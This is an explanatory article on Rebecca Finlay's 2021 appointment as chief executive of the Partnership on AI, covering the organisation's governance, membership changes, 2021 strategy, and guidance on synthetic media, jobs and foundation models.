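# Rebecca Finlay's appointment as chief executive of the Partnership on AI in 2021

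## The Partnership on AI and its change of leadership

On October 26, 2021, the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit in San Francisco, announced that its board had appointed Rebecca Finlay as chief executive. PAI brings technology companies together with universities, media organisations and civil society groups, such as human rights organisations, to write shared guidance on artificial intelligence. Finlay had been acting executive director since February, after Terah Lyons, who had led PAI since 2017, left.

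Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and then chair of PAI's board, told member organisations of the appointment in a letter. Horvitz says in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO* that the directors chose Finlay unanimously after "an extensive international search" and that the appointment took effect immediately.

### Founding and purpose

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its London laboratory, DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) on September 28, 2016. Apple had worked with the others since before the launch and formally joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to MacRumors' *Apple Joins Partnership on AI* (2017).

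The companies promised research and recommended practices on fairness, transparency, privacy, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. They also said that PAI did not intend to lobby governments. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote on behalf of DeepMind that the partnership was meant to open the discussion of AI to people outside the companies and to build new forms of accountability. Parloff (2016) was more skeptical that same day in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, writing that the venture seemed at least partly intended to defuse public fear of AI, just as its members were using the technology to compete with one another in consumer electronics and business software. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, came close to agreeing when he spoke of improving "customer trust".

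Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* said in early 2021 that AI researchers from the six companies led PAI's founding in late 2016, and that PAI became a multi-sector organisation only in 2017, when six directors from nonprofits joined the board. They included Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and the economist Jason Furman, whom TechNewsWorld listed beside the six company directors. PAI now describes its founders as a coalition of companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, which merges these two stages.

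Companies are not required to join PAI or to follow what it publishes. Its staff draft recommendations with the help of steering committees, small groups of invited members and outside experts, and some organisations then try out the recommendations in pilot projects. Partnership on AI's *How We Work* lists "potential for recommendations to be adopted by Partners" among the criteria for taking up a subject. *Fostering a trustworthy AI* (Kertscher, 2025), a profile for McGill University's alumni magazine, quotes a podcast interview in which Finlay described the work as a service to organisations that already want to behave responsibly and need a clear picture of what that involves.

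### Who decides what

PAI calls its member organisations Partners. Any company or organisation may apply, but the board must approve each application. For-profit Partners make a charitable contribution every year.

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and nonprofit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share one seat and rotate it each year. The founding companies' directors serve limited terms, but their successors have tended to come from the same company. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), for example, introduced Jerremy Holland of Apple and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook as successors to Apple's Tom Gruber and Facebook's Yann LeCun.

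Companies held half the seats on the board but made up about a sixth of the members. The country-by-country figures in Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), the annual report for Finlay's first year, add up to 95 Partners, of which 15 were companies. The board's parity rule prevents companies and nonprofits from outvoting each other, even though most members were nonprofits and universities.

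Directors approve PAI's overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide the substance or results of individual projects. PAI says the rule is meant to keep directors from dictating findings, including findings that conflict with the founding companies' profits. The rule protects a report once work on it has begun. It does less to protect earlier choices, because the same directors set the strategy, admit the Partners and appoint the chief executive. A company that wanted to steer PAI would best do so through those decisions, which is one reason a change of leader is worth following closely.

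### From Lyons to Finlay

PAI was a year old when it hired Lyons as founding executive director in October 2017. Lyons came from a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation and had earlier advised the US chief technology officer at the White House, where she co-directed an initiative on the future of AI. PAI asked her to set up a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, choose priorities within each of its themes and start working groups. In the same announcement, PAI added 21 new Partners to its existing 32, including Amnesty International and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

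PAI announced Lyons's departure on December 16, 2020, and she stayed in the post until January 31, 2021, though short accounts often have her leaving in 2020. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020), Lyons said she was leaving "to pursue a new opportunity and to take time for personal commitments". Horvitz thanked her for three years of service, named Finlay as acting executive director and promised a global search for a permanent one.

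Neither Lyons nor her board chair connected her departure with the exits of Baidu and Access Now earlier in 2020, and the dates alone are no evidence of a connection. But disagreements seldom appear in a joint farewell like theirs, and PAI wrote nearly everything public about the handover. According to MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*, a speaker biography, she later advised the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group on AI and geopolitics, was an executive in residence at the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners, and in January 2024 joined the bank JPMorgan Chase, where she heads AI policy. The biography does not date the first two posts, so the "new opportunity" remains unidentified.

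Finlay had joined PAI's board in early 2020. At the time she worked for one of PAI's Partners, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), as vice-president for engagement and public policy. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* introduced her together with Thore Graepel of DeepMind and Prem Natarajan of Amazon, both of whom took over seats that their employers already held.

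Finlay had worked in partnerships, public affairs and policy, but not as an AI researcher or engineer. She studied history and political science at McGill University in Montreal, took a further degree at Cambridge, and began her career in the private sector, where her posts included one in partnership marketing at Bank One International. She later directed public affairs and cancer control for the Canadian Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute of Canada. In 2014 she founded a practice at CIFAR to bring the institute's research to industry, civil society and government. In 2017 she launched its AI & Society programme, which supported international working groups on the questions that AI raises for public policy. In 2019 she added the CIFAR Solution Networks, which supported international teams working over several years on responsible uses of AI. Much of this work resembled PAI's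 own, which involves bringing together people from different sectors and finding funding for their work.

After an international search, the board chose Finlay, who was already doing the job. In his letter to Partners, Horvitz gave the board's reasons, which included her record before PAI, chiefly her experience of leading international projects that involve many kinds of organisation. He also said that in her months in charge she had run a successful planning process in consultation with Partners, concentrated PAI on its most effective programmes, and had good relations with the board, staff and Partners. In the press release, he also mentioned the timing, as PAI was about to "set our course for the next five years". Finlay had just led the drafting of that plan, so continuity was presumably part of her appeal.

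Horvitz did not tell Partners how many candidates the board had considered, or whether Finlay, who had kept her board seat when she became acting head, took part in the vote. A list of directors that the Partnership on AI (PAI) published during those months has thirteen names, seven from the founding companies and six others. The two groups are equal only if Google and DeepMind, which both appear, count as the one seat they shared, and if Finlay, by then listed under PAI itself, counts as a nonprofit director. Counted that way, PAI's own acting head held one of the six seats meant to offset the companies. Boards often give their chief executive a seat, and nothing suggests that the arrangement broke a rule, but it left one fewer nonprofit director from outside PAI.

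The board set out to find an executive director in December 2020, but it gave the person it appointed ten months later the title of chief executive.

### The plan of 2021

Finlay took over the five programmes that Lyons and Horvitz had described in the joint statement. PAI had settled the wording of its vision, mission and values only in 2020, and it lacked a current strategy. Within two weeks of starting, Finlay told Partners in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that PAI would renew its strategic plan in consultation with them.

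The consultation opened on March 11, 2021, with a letter signed by Finlay and Horvitz. They gave Partners two months to respond to questions that included what PAI could contribute that others could not, how it might support each Partner's own priorities, and what new ways of working would bring in a wider range of voices. In *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input* (Finlay, 2021), she and Horvitz admitted that PAI had work to do to expose and counter "structural power differences within PAI's community". They did not say whose power they meant, but Partners must have understood this to include the power of the large companies that founded PAI and help to pay for it, especially since Access Now had resigned a few months before, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking.

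PAI published the contents of the resulting plan on its website. The core of it is a theory of change, which is a statement of how an organisation expects its activities to lead to the effects it wants. As Partnership on AI's *Our Process* lays it out, PAI will produce three results:

- meetings across sectors and countries that include the people most at risk of harm from AI
- useful guidance and tools
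- public reports on how far Partners and governments have changed what they do

The Partnership hopes these will contribute to four wider outcomes: an inclusive international community of Partners, a better-informed public, new public policy, and changed practice among Partners and beyond.

PAI undertook to measure its success by the three results. This makes the plan easier to fulfil than it first looks, because an organisation can hold meetings and publish guidance without any company altering a product. The progress reports are more demanding, because they would require PAI to state publicly whether its own Partners, some of which also fund it, had made progress. None of the three results had a numerical target.

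The plan also set criteria for choosing subjects. A topic for a meeting should need the views of several sectors, involve a hard problem on which those views may differ, and require the expertise of technologists at companies. For a longer project, PAI must have the skills and the access to data to make recommendations, the issue must need a public voice like PAI's, the project must fit with the rest of PAI's work, and Partners must be committed to it, for instance with money or staff time. The last condition is sensible for a small organisation whose guidance is voluntary, but PAI will struggle to start work on a subject if no Partner wants to commit resources to it, even if the subject matters a great deal to people outside the organisation.

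Alongside the plan came a new process for working with Partners, which PAI intended to put into operation in 2022. Partners help identify and discuss topics, contribute expertise while PAI drafts its guidance, and take part in pilots and policy meetings once the guidance is out. As for the power differences, the published contents of the plan make an "inclusive and equitable" community the first of the four outcomes and leave the composition of the board and the rules of admission unchanged. PAI made one early staff change in November 2021, when it created the post of head of inclusive research and design and gave it to Tina Park, who was already a research fellow there.

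Finlay presented the plan to Partners that December. She told them that bringing different sectors together was perhaps harder than when PAI began. She also said she had heard in the consultation that PAI "needs to renew and redefine its partnership with you", according to Partnership on AI's *Envisioning the Next 5 Years in AI*. Three of the four panellists that day came from nonprofits and the fourth from IBM. A month later she took the plan to three online forums, timed for different parts of the world. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Perspectives* (2022), her conversation partners there came from three companies, Samsung, DeepMind and Intuit, but every Partner could ask questions.

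### Three board chairs

Finlay has remained chief executive beyond the terms of both Horvitz, the chair who appointed her, and his successor, Holland. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) named Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as the first co-chairs. Holland succeeded Horvitz in October 2023 (Partnership on AI, 2023). Holland directed AI research at Apple and had by then sat on the board for five years. Horvitz remained a director with the title of chair emeritus.

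In 2026 Holland's term ended, and Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, became chair. Aythora had joined the board while Horvitz still led it and had been a vice-chair under Holland. Unlike Horvitz, Suleyman and Holland, he does not come from a founding company. The two new vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, and Natarajan, who joined the board alongside Finlay in 2020 while at Amazon and now works for the bank Capital One. Partnership on AI quoted Finlay as its chief executive when it announced the three appointments. She had also signed its *Annual Report 2025* in that role.

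## Baidu and Access Now leave, and who has joined since

PAI lost two well-known members in 2020, the last full year of Lyons's leadership. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, left in June, and Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in October. Baidu said little about its reasons, while Access Now questioned in a published letter whether PAI's way of working could achieve much. Finlay inherited that way of working when she took over less than four months later.

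### Baidu

Baidu joined in October 2018 as PAI's first Chinese member. The timing was awkward because, as CNN (2018) noted, technology was central to a trade war between the United States and China, and China banned some of the companies Baidu was joining. PAI called Baidu's admission "the beginning of PAI's entrance into China" and hoped that more Chinese members would follow. Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China.

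Baidu gave financial pressure as its reason for leaving. It also said it was "in discussions about renewing our membership", according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website. Companies contribute to PAI every year, so Baidu may have let its membership lapse.

*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions experts who thought US-China tension was a bigger reason for Baidu's departure than money. Other coverage put that explanation in the headline, as in *Baidu ends participation in AI alliance as US-China relations deteriorate* (2020). The DeepLearning.AI summary also cites Wired's estimate that companies paid PAI a few hundred thousand dollars. A contribution of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion.

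The political explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing and outside opinion. Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) listed 23 companies in January 2020. Seven of them were missing from the next list, in February 2021: Baidu, Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. Baidu had been the only Chinese member, so tension with China can hardly account for the other six departures. A contribution that is small for a company can still look large to the department that pays it, particularly in the first year of a pandemic. Baidu may have had both political and financial reasons, since a Chinese company that expected little from a US-led group would have been quick to save the money.

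Baidu does not seem to have rejoined. Neither it nor any other Chinese AI developer is on PAI's Partner lists for 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Concordia AI joined in October 2025. It is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that researches AI safety and advises AI companies. It can tell other Partners what Chinese developers are doing, but it cannot adopt PAI's guidance on those developers' behalf.

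### Access Now's letter

When Access Now joined PAI, about a year before it resigned, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments also needed to enforce existing safeguards and develop new, binding ones. It hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but PAI had no power to enforce anything.

In its resignation letter, published on October 13, 2020, Access Now said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI, but gave no examples. It also said it had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

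Access Now also objected to what PAI published. It wrote that members' views differed so radically that the results were of little use to an organisation with strong positions of its own. It wanted human rights impact assessments, which examine whose rights a system could harm, and red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit. It rejected approaches based on ethics, risk management or "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It was also campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. More governments were becoming open to such bans, and Access Now preferred to spend its time pursuing them.

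PAI could have addressed the complaint that it had little effect on companies, for example by asking each company to answer civil society's comments in writing and publishing the answers. The disagreement over bans was much harder to resolve. PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, both founders and among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as VentureBeat (2020) pointed out. They also included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. No statement on bans could have satisfied all five, and PAI would still have disappointed Access Now on this point even if it had been much better at changing companies.

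PAI sometimes took positions without waiting for agreement. In early 2020 it described itself as an independent organisation whose Partners contribute to its decisions but never individually dictate them. In April 2020 it opposed the US attorney general's plan to use an algorithm called PATTERN in deciding which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. PATTERN predicts the risk that a prisoner will be rearrested. PAI said an earlier version had put 7% of Black men in the lowest risk category, compared with 30% of white men, and argued that using the scores would probably widen racial disparities. It added that a prediction of rearrest gives little information about whether someone will commit a crime while confined at home.

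So PAI could tell a government not to use a particular system. But PATTERN belonged to the federal prison service, while two of PAI's founders sold facial recognition. When the ACLU, EFF and other rights groups joined in 2017, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* raised the question of how much influence they would have where their views conflicted with the companies' business interests. The contrast between the two cases is consistent with those interests having kept PAI quiet about facial recognition, but does not prove it.

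### PAI's reply and the case for staying

Lyons answered the letter in an interview with VentureBeat. She said that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and that it takes a long time "to move industry practice in meaningful ways". She saw early signs of progress in "incremental choices" that companies had made because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots manipulated video. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies that had participated.

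On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and is not always in the best position to take a stance. PAI had instead published an educational guide to the technology. This is a reasonable policy for a small nonprofit, but Lyons did not explain why PAI was badly placed to judge a technology that its members both made and campaigned against.

The reply also did little to answer the complaint about companies. A company can enter a contest to detect other people's fakes without changing its own products or consulting anyone. The fairness work may have had more effect, but outsiders could not check, because PAI would not say who had been involved. It also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. This lack of disclosure makes Access Now's claim that civil society's role was shrinking just as hard to verify.

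VentureBeat also asked about the concentration of power in technology companies. A week earlier, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founders of PAI, were monopolies. Lyons said that PAI had not produced any research on AI's part in that concentration or set up a steering committee for it. It did have an initiative on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely.

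Rights groups still had good reasons to stay. Membership did not stop the ACLU, Amnesty or EFF from campaigning for bans, so a group could fight Amazon in a state legislature and still argue with its staff over a draft at PAI. If every such group resigned, PAI would presumably go on writing guidance, with fewer people to object. Some groups also shared an interest with the companies. In PAI's 2019 report, Sam Gregory of WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, credited PAI with helping Partners prepare for malicious synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered with AI) in a way "not centered just on the Global North". PAI selected that testimonial, but neither WITNESS nor Facebook wanted convincing fakes to spread unnoticed.

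The ACLU became more involved in PAI. Esha Bhandari, a deputy director of the ACLU's project on speech, privacy and technology, served on PAI's steering committee for safety-critical AI. In PAI's *2023 Annual Report*, she described its effort to set out best practices for foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, as "a critical contribution to public discussion". She joined PAI's board in 2024. That year, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Janet Haven of Data & Society, two research organisations that study AI's effects on society, sat on PAI's committee on philanthropy, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

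Staying also has drawbacks, because it takes up staff time and a rights group's name on the member list makes PAI more credible even when companies ignore the group's advice. Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States and while PAI had no position on the technology. Access Now's priority was a ban on the technology, so its decision to put its effort elsewhere looks sound. A group that mainly wanted better labels on synthetic media had more reason to stay.

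### Who stayed and who left

If Access Now was right that civil society was losing ground, the membership figures do not show it.

| Date of count | Partners | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | more than 100 | 23 | 20–25% |
| February 2021 | 98 | 17 | 17% |
| End of 2021 | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| End of 2023 | 119 | 19 | 16% |

Companies' share of the Partners fell in the year Access Now resigned, though a little of the drop came from PAI moving the New York Times into a new media category. PAI had 128 Partners in 2024 but did not publish a breakdown. About 23 of the roughly 140 names on the 2025 list are companies, again close to 16%.

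However, Access Now's complaint was about influence, and a count of members does not show whose comments end up in a document. Money can also bring influence, and according to PAI, companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025, about three times their share of the membership.

The categories are also loose. The 74 civil society Partners of 2023 included United Nations agencies, large grant-making foundations and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. PAI had listed OpenAI under industry in 2020 and 2021, and its website lists both OpenAI and Fairly AI, another of the 74, under industry. Moving the two to industry would raise the companies' share in 2023 only slightly, to 18%. The classification matters more on the board because of its parity rule. The fourteen directors named in the 2023 report split seven to seven only if OpenAI's representative is counted as nonprofit.

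Companies have been much more likely to leave than nonprofits. Only ten of the 23 companies listed in January 2020 were still on the list for 2025. Seven of those ten were the founders, counting Google and DeepMind separately, and the others were Intel, OpenAI and Sony. Of the 50 nonprofits on the 2020 list, 44 remained, allowing for name changes. They included the ACLU, AI Now, Article 19 and Data & Society. Access Now's resignation did not lead many other nonprofits to leave. But PAI requires a yearly contribution only from companies, so a nonprofit can remain a Partner for years without being very active or satisfied.

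Besides Access Now, the nonprofits that left were Amnesty, EFF, the British think tank Doteveryone, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the union federation UNI Global Union. Amnesty, a member since October 2017, left between January 2020 and February 2021. EFF was still a Partner in February 2021 but not at the end of 2023.

Human Rights Watch had left earlier. It joined in May 2017, according to Associations Now's *Partnership AI Welcomes New Members Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017), and was already missing from the January 2020 list. VentureBeat still called it a member in October 2020, probably relying on older information.

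None of these three groups appears to have given a public reason. Access Now, Amnesty and EFF all supported bans on facial recognition, so they could have shared a frustration, but the ACLU also supported bans and stayed. Absence from a list is weak evidence of protest, because PAI left the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the fact-checking group Meedan off its 2024 list, although all three were on the lists for 2023 and 2025. Christina Colclough, who praised PAI in 2020 as an official of UNI Global Union, joined PAI's board in 2025, when the union was no longer a Partner.

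### New members under Finlay

PAI announced 12 new Partners in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Partners also continued to leave. PAI grew from 119 Partners at the end of 2023 to 128 in 2024, eight fewer than it would have had if nobody had left. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* now gives the total as 142.

Finlay had promised Partners a more international community. The Partnership on AI listed 68 of its 95 Partners in 2021 as being in North America, one in Africa and none in Latin America. Data Privacy Brazil has since joined. The ten Partners that the Partnership welcomed in October 2025 had headquarters in seven countries and included South Korea's government AI safety institute and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. Even so, the roughly 140 Partners that month came from 17 countries, compared with 13 for the 98 Partners in early 2021.

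Many of the new companies use AI in their business or advise others on it. They include Capital One, Mastercard, the law firm A&O Shearman and Lyons's current employer, JPMorgan Chase. Salesforce left in 2020 and has not returned as a Partner, but one of its executives works with PAI's committee on the use of AI in large organisations.

PAI has had less success recruiting and keeping newer developers of foundation models. Inflection AI was a Partner in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was not on any of the lists.

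## What PAI has worked on under Finlay

All five programmes Finlay inherited had work in progress. PAI's three main documents of 2023 continued these programmes, though PAI drafted them after she arrived. The second column of the table comes from the joint statement by Lyons and Horvitz.

| Programme | Under way in 2020 | Later work on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, transparency and accountability | Studies of risk scores in criminal justice; research on diversity in the AI industry | Paper on demographic data and fair algorithms (2021); guidelines on such data (2025) |
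| Safety-critical AI | A public database of AI incidents; advice on publishing risky research | Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment (2023) |
| ABOUT ML | Methods for documenting machine-learning systems | Revised reference document (2021); pilot reports (2023 and 2024) |
| AI, labour and the economy | The Shared Prosperity initiative; research on the people who label data | Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity (2023) |
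| AI and media integrity | Research on labels for manipulated media and on detection tools | Synthetic Media Framework (2023) |

Finlay probably had little part in starting much of what PAI published in 2021. In May, three months after she became acting head, PAI issued six recommendations on publishing AI research responsibly and an agenda for spreading the economic gains from AI, according to Partnership on AI's annual report for that year. Both came from projects already under way when Lyons left. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Partnership on AI, 2025), PAI traces its work on synthetic media back further, to a group it brought together in May 2019.

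Only the labour programme has kept its name. Media integrity led to a new area, AI and Human Connection, in 2025, and safety-critical AI is now called AI Safety. The 2026 website menu on Partnership on AI's *Announcements* page no longer lists fairness and ABOUT ML as separate areas.

### The Synthetic Media Framework

PAI published the Framework on February 27, 2023, after a year of drafting. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and more than 50 organisations contributed, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. One contributor, WITNESS, explained in *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (WITNESS, 2023) that it wanted the text to reflect threats that at-risk communities had identified. PAI deliberately limited policymakers' involvement and had the final say on the wording.

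*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (Partnership on AI, 2023) contains 20 recommendations, which PAI divided by role:

- **Everyone** (3 recommendations) should work together against harmful uses, share what they learn and take reasonable steps to limit harm.
- **Builders** (6), who make the tools, should explain what the tools can do, mark their output as synthetic and publish rules for users.
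- **Creators** (2) should be open about how they obtained consent from the people they depict, and should disclose synthetic elements, especially where audiences would otherwise misread the content.
- **Distributors** (9), meaning publishers and online platforms, should disclose synthetic content that they detect, publish a policy and act promptly when they find harmful material.

PAI distinguishes between direct and indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure is something a viewer can see or hear, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is information inside the file that a platform's software can read, such as a record of which tool produced the file.

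Ten organisations supported the Framework at its launch: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and three synthetic media start-ups, Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft joined in June, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023). By the end of the year, the Framework had 18 supporters, including Google.

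Supporters agreed to attend meetings and contribute a yearly case study on how they had explored the Framework in practice. PAI said it would not audit or certify anyone, and told readers to think of the document as a constitution rather than a set of laws.

PAI has not kept to the yearly schedule. It published the case studies, one from each supporter, in three batches in March 2024, November 2024 and 2025. It had also planned to revise the Framework every year. Claire Leibowicz, who led the work, and a colleague listed at least six changes for future versions in *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), including a clearer threshold for when content is synthetic enough to need a label. But the Framework's web page, which includes the 2025 case studies, still has the 20 recommendations of February 2023.

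### Guidance on jobs and on foundation models

PAI published the Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity in June 2023 for companies that make AI, employers that use it, labour organisers and policymakers. PAI asks them to work out how an AI system is likely to affect the labour market and job quality, and to give workers a say in how employers develop and use it. The guidelines draw on more than three years of research, including interviews with workers, and come with two tools.

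PAI had been more ambitious in its 2021 agenda, where it called for "shared prosperity targets", verifiable criteria that AI companies would have to meet, and said it was developing them. It presented the 2023 document as a way for organisations to make better-informed decisions, which leaves outsiders with much less to hold a company to.

PAI produced the Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment more quickly. It held a first workshop in April 2023, set up a working group in July and published the guidance in October, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The guidance is for companies that develop and release large general models. Finlay has said it covers 22 points at which a developer should disclose risks and check that safeguards are in place, from research before a model's release to monitoring afterwards. It takes account of different types of model and ways of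 releasing them, including open release, which lets others download and alter a model.

More than 50 organisations also helped with this guidance, according to Partnership on AI's annual report for 2023. The report says the jobs guidelines received 13 endorsements and the model guidance more than ten. It quotes two endorsers of each, and all four had ties to PAI. Lama Nachman of Intel and Joelle Pineau of Meta sat on its board, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU sat on a steering committee, and the workers' group United for Respect was a Partner. Their praise may well have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of how companies outside PAI received the documents.

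### How Meta applied one recommendation

Under Recommendation 12 of the Framework, distributors should accurately disclose synthetic content from users or other third parties when they "confidently detect" it. Meta's case study is about this kind of disclosure.

Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on content across its platforms in May 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. It relied partly on standard signals that editing software leaves in a file. But some programs left those signals even after minor retouching, so real photographs also received the label. This "surprised many content creators", according to PAI's summary of the case. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* described photographers as "on the warpath". Meta then changed the label to "AI info", which covers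 content made or edited with AI.

Meta followed the recommendation, found that its label was misleading people and corrected it. The new label, "AI info", is less likely to be wrong but also less informative, because it could mean that a picture is entirely artificial or that someone removed a speck of dust from it. PAI used the case in *Towards Responsible AI Content* (Partnership on AI) to argue for a better definition of which edits matter. It suggested counting a change that shows someone saying something they never said, but not ordinary colour correction.

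It is harder to tell whether Meta would have acted differently without PAI. Meta had supported the Framework for eight months when it announced its labelling plans in February 2024, so the Framework could have influenced those plans. But Meta was also working with other companies on technical standards for labels, and its users' complaints are enough to explain the change of wording.

### Did companies change what they do?

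Among the other case studies, CBC News explained why it decided not to use AI to conceal a source's identity, while the BBC described using face swapping to protect people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. TikTok wrote about a switch that lets users declare AI-generated posts, and said the Framework's list of potential harms was useful, according to PAI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. Google partly disagreed with the emphasis on labels, arguing that a simple AI-or-not label can make it harder for people to judge what to trust, as PAI reports in *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*.

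PAI required the case studies because it could not force companies to comply. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge the criticism that technology companies promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation, and write that "this is often true." They hoped outside groups could use the published cases to hold companies to account. But companies chose their own subjects and how much to reveal, even though PAI pressed them for more detail, so a company could pick a decision it was comfortable discussing.

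Outside tests have had less favourable results. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos and published the results in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram, which Meta owns, labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since the first test. Indicator also found that Meta did not seem to be adding the standard origin data to images from its own generator, although the Framework asks builders to make their best efforts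 to embed such data.

AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, also found labels missing. TikTok had labelled about half of the posts with AI imagery in its search results, and Instagram had labelled 23%, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

Neither group set out to test the Framework, but four of Indicator's five platforms belong to Framework supporters. The exception, Pinterest, did best in the first test and tied for first in the second. One non-supporter is too few to prove that signing makes no difference, but nothing in the results suggests that it helps. A platform can also miss most synthetic images without breaching Recommendation 12, which applies only to content that the platform confidently detects.

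Leibowicz told Indicator after its first test that the results proved the need for "rigorous verification" and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". PAI had declined to take on verification when it launched the Framework.

PAI also claims a specific influence on OpenAI. In its 2023 report, PAI says that OpenAI, while developing GPT-4, committed to PAI's guidelines on sourcing work from the people who label the data AI systems learn from. If OpenAI kept to them, the guidelines may have improved conditions for some of these workers, but the report has no details of pay or hours. PAI's work on this subject also began under Lyons, and its first paper came out in spring 2021, after workshops that included OpenAI.

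PAI's 2023 report offers three citations by Partners in their own work as a sign that the foundation model guidance was being used. A citation is some evidence that a company has read the guidance, but it doesn't show that the company delayed or altered a model because of it. PAI followed up in 2025 with a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, which comes closer to the public reporting on Partners that it had promised in its 2021 plan.

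### Working with governments

PAI answered two US government requests for advice in 2021, but it did much more policy work from 2023. In October 2023 it appointed 14 experts to a policy steering committee and held its first policy forum, in Britain. In November it advised the US Federal Election Commission on AI in campaign advertisements.

Finlay attended the UK AI Safety Summit the same month, in PAI's words "to represent civil society". That description is generous, since PAI reserves half its board seats for companies. Her attendance suggests that PAI had become a convenient guest for governments that wanted to include someone other than a technology company.

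In 2024 PAI compared what eight policy frameworks require developers to document about foundation models. It worried that inconsistent rules would make good practice harder to follow. PAI's annual report for that year also lists US government publications that cite its work. Three of them, including two drafts, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others came from the Departments of Labor and State, the aid agency USAID and the telecommunications agency NTIA. PAI says NIST later also cited the 2025 progress report.

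This is better evidence of influence than downloads or endorsements, because the agencies did not have to mention PAI. However, a citation can be anything from a footnote to the basis of a policy, and PAI lists them all without distinguishing between them.

PAI then worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers of large models comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board approved the code in 2025. PAI lists "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice" among the year's achievements in its annual report but does not identify any provision it shaped.

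A separate EU code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and Meta said in July 2026 that it would sign this one. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta's vice-president for European public policy named PAI as one of the forums through which the company works with others on labelling. As such codes and the laws behind them take effect, it will become harder to tell whether a company labels content because of PAI or because of regulators.

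### Finlay on mistakes and jobs

Finlay gave her fullest account of PAI's approach in *Sharing AI Mistakes*, a 2024 podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review. Sam Ransbotham, one of the hosts, asked how PAI reaches companies that have no wish to behave well. Finlay answered that governments have to protect people from harm and that nothing PAI does should stop appropriate regulation. She saw PAI's guidance as useful to willing companies and to policymakers who need to understand the technology.

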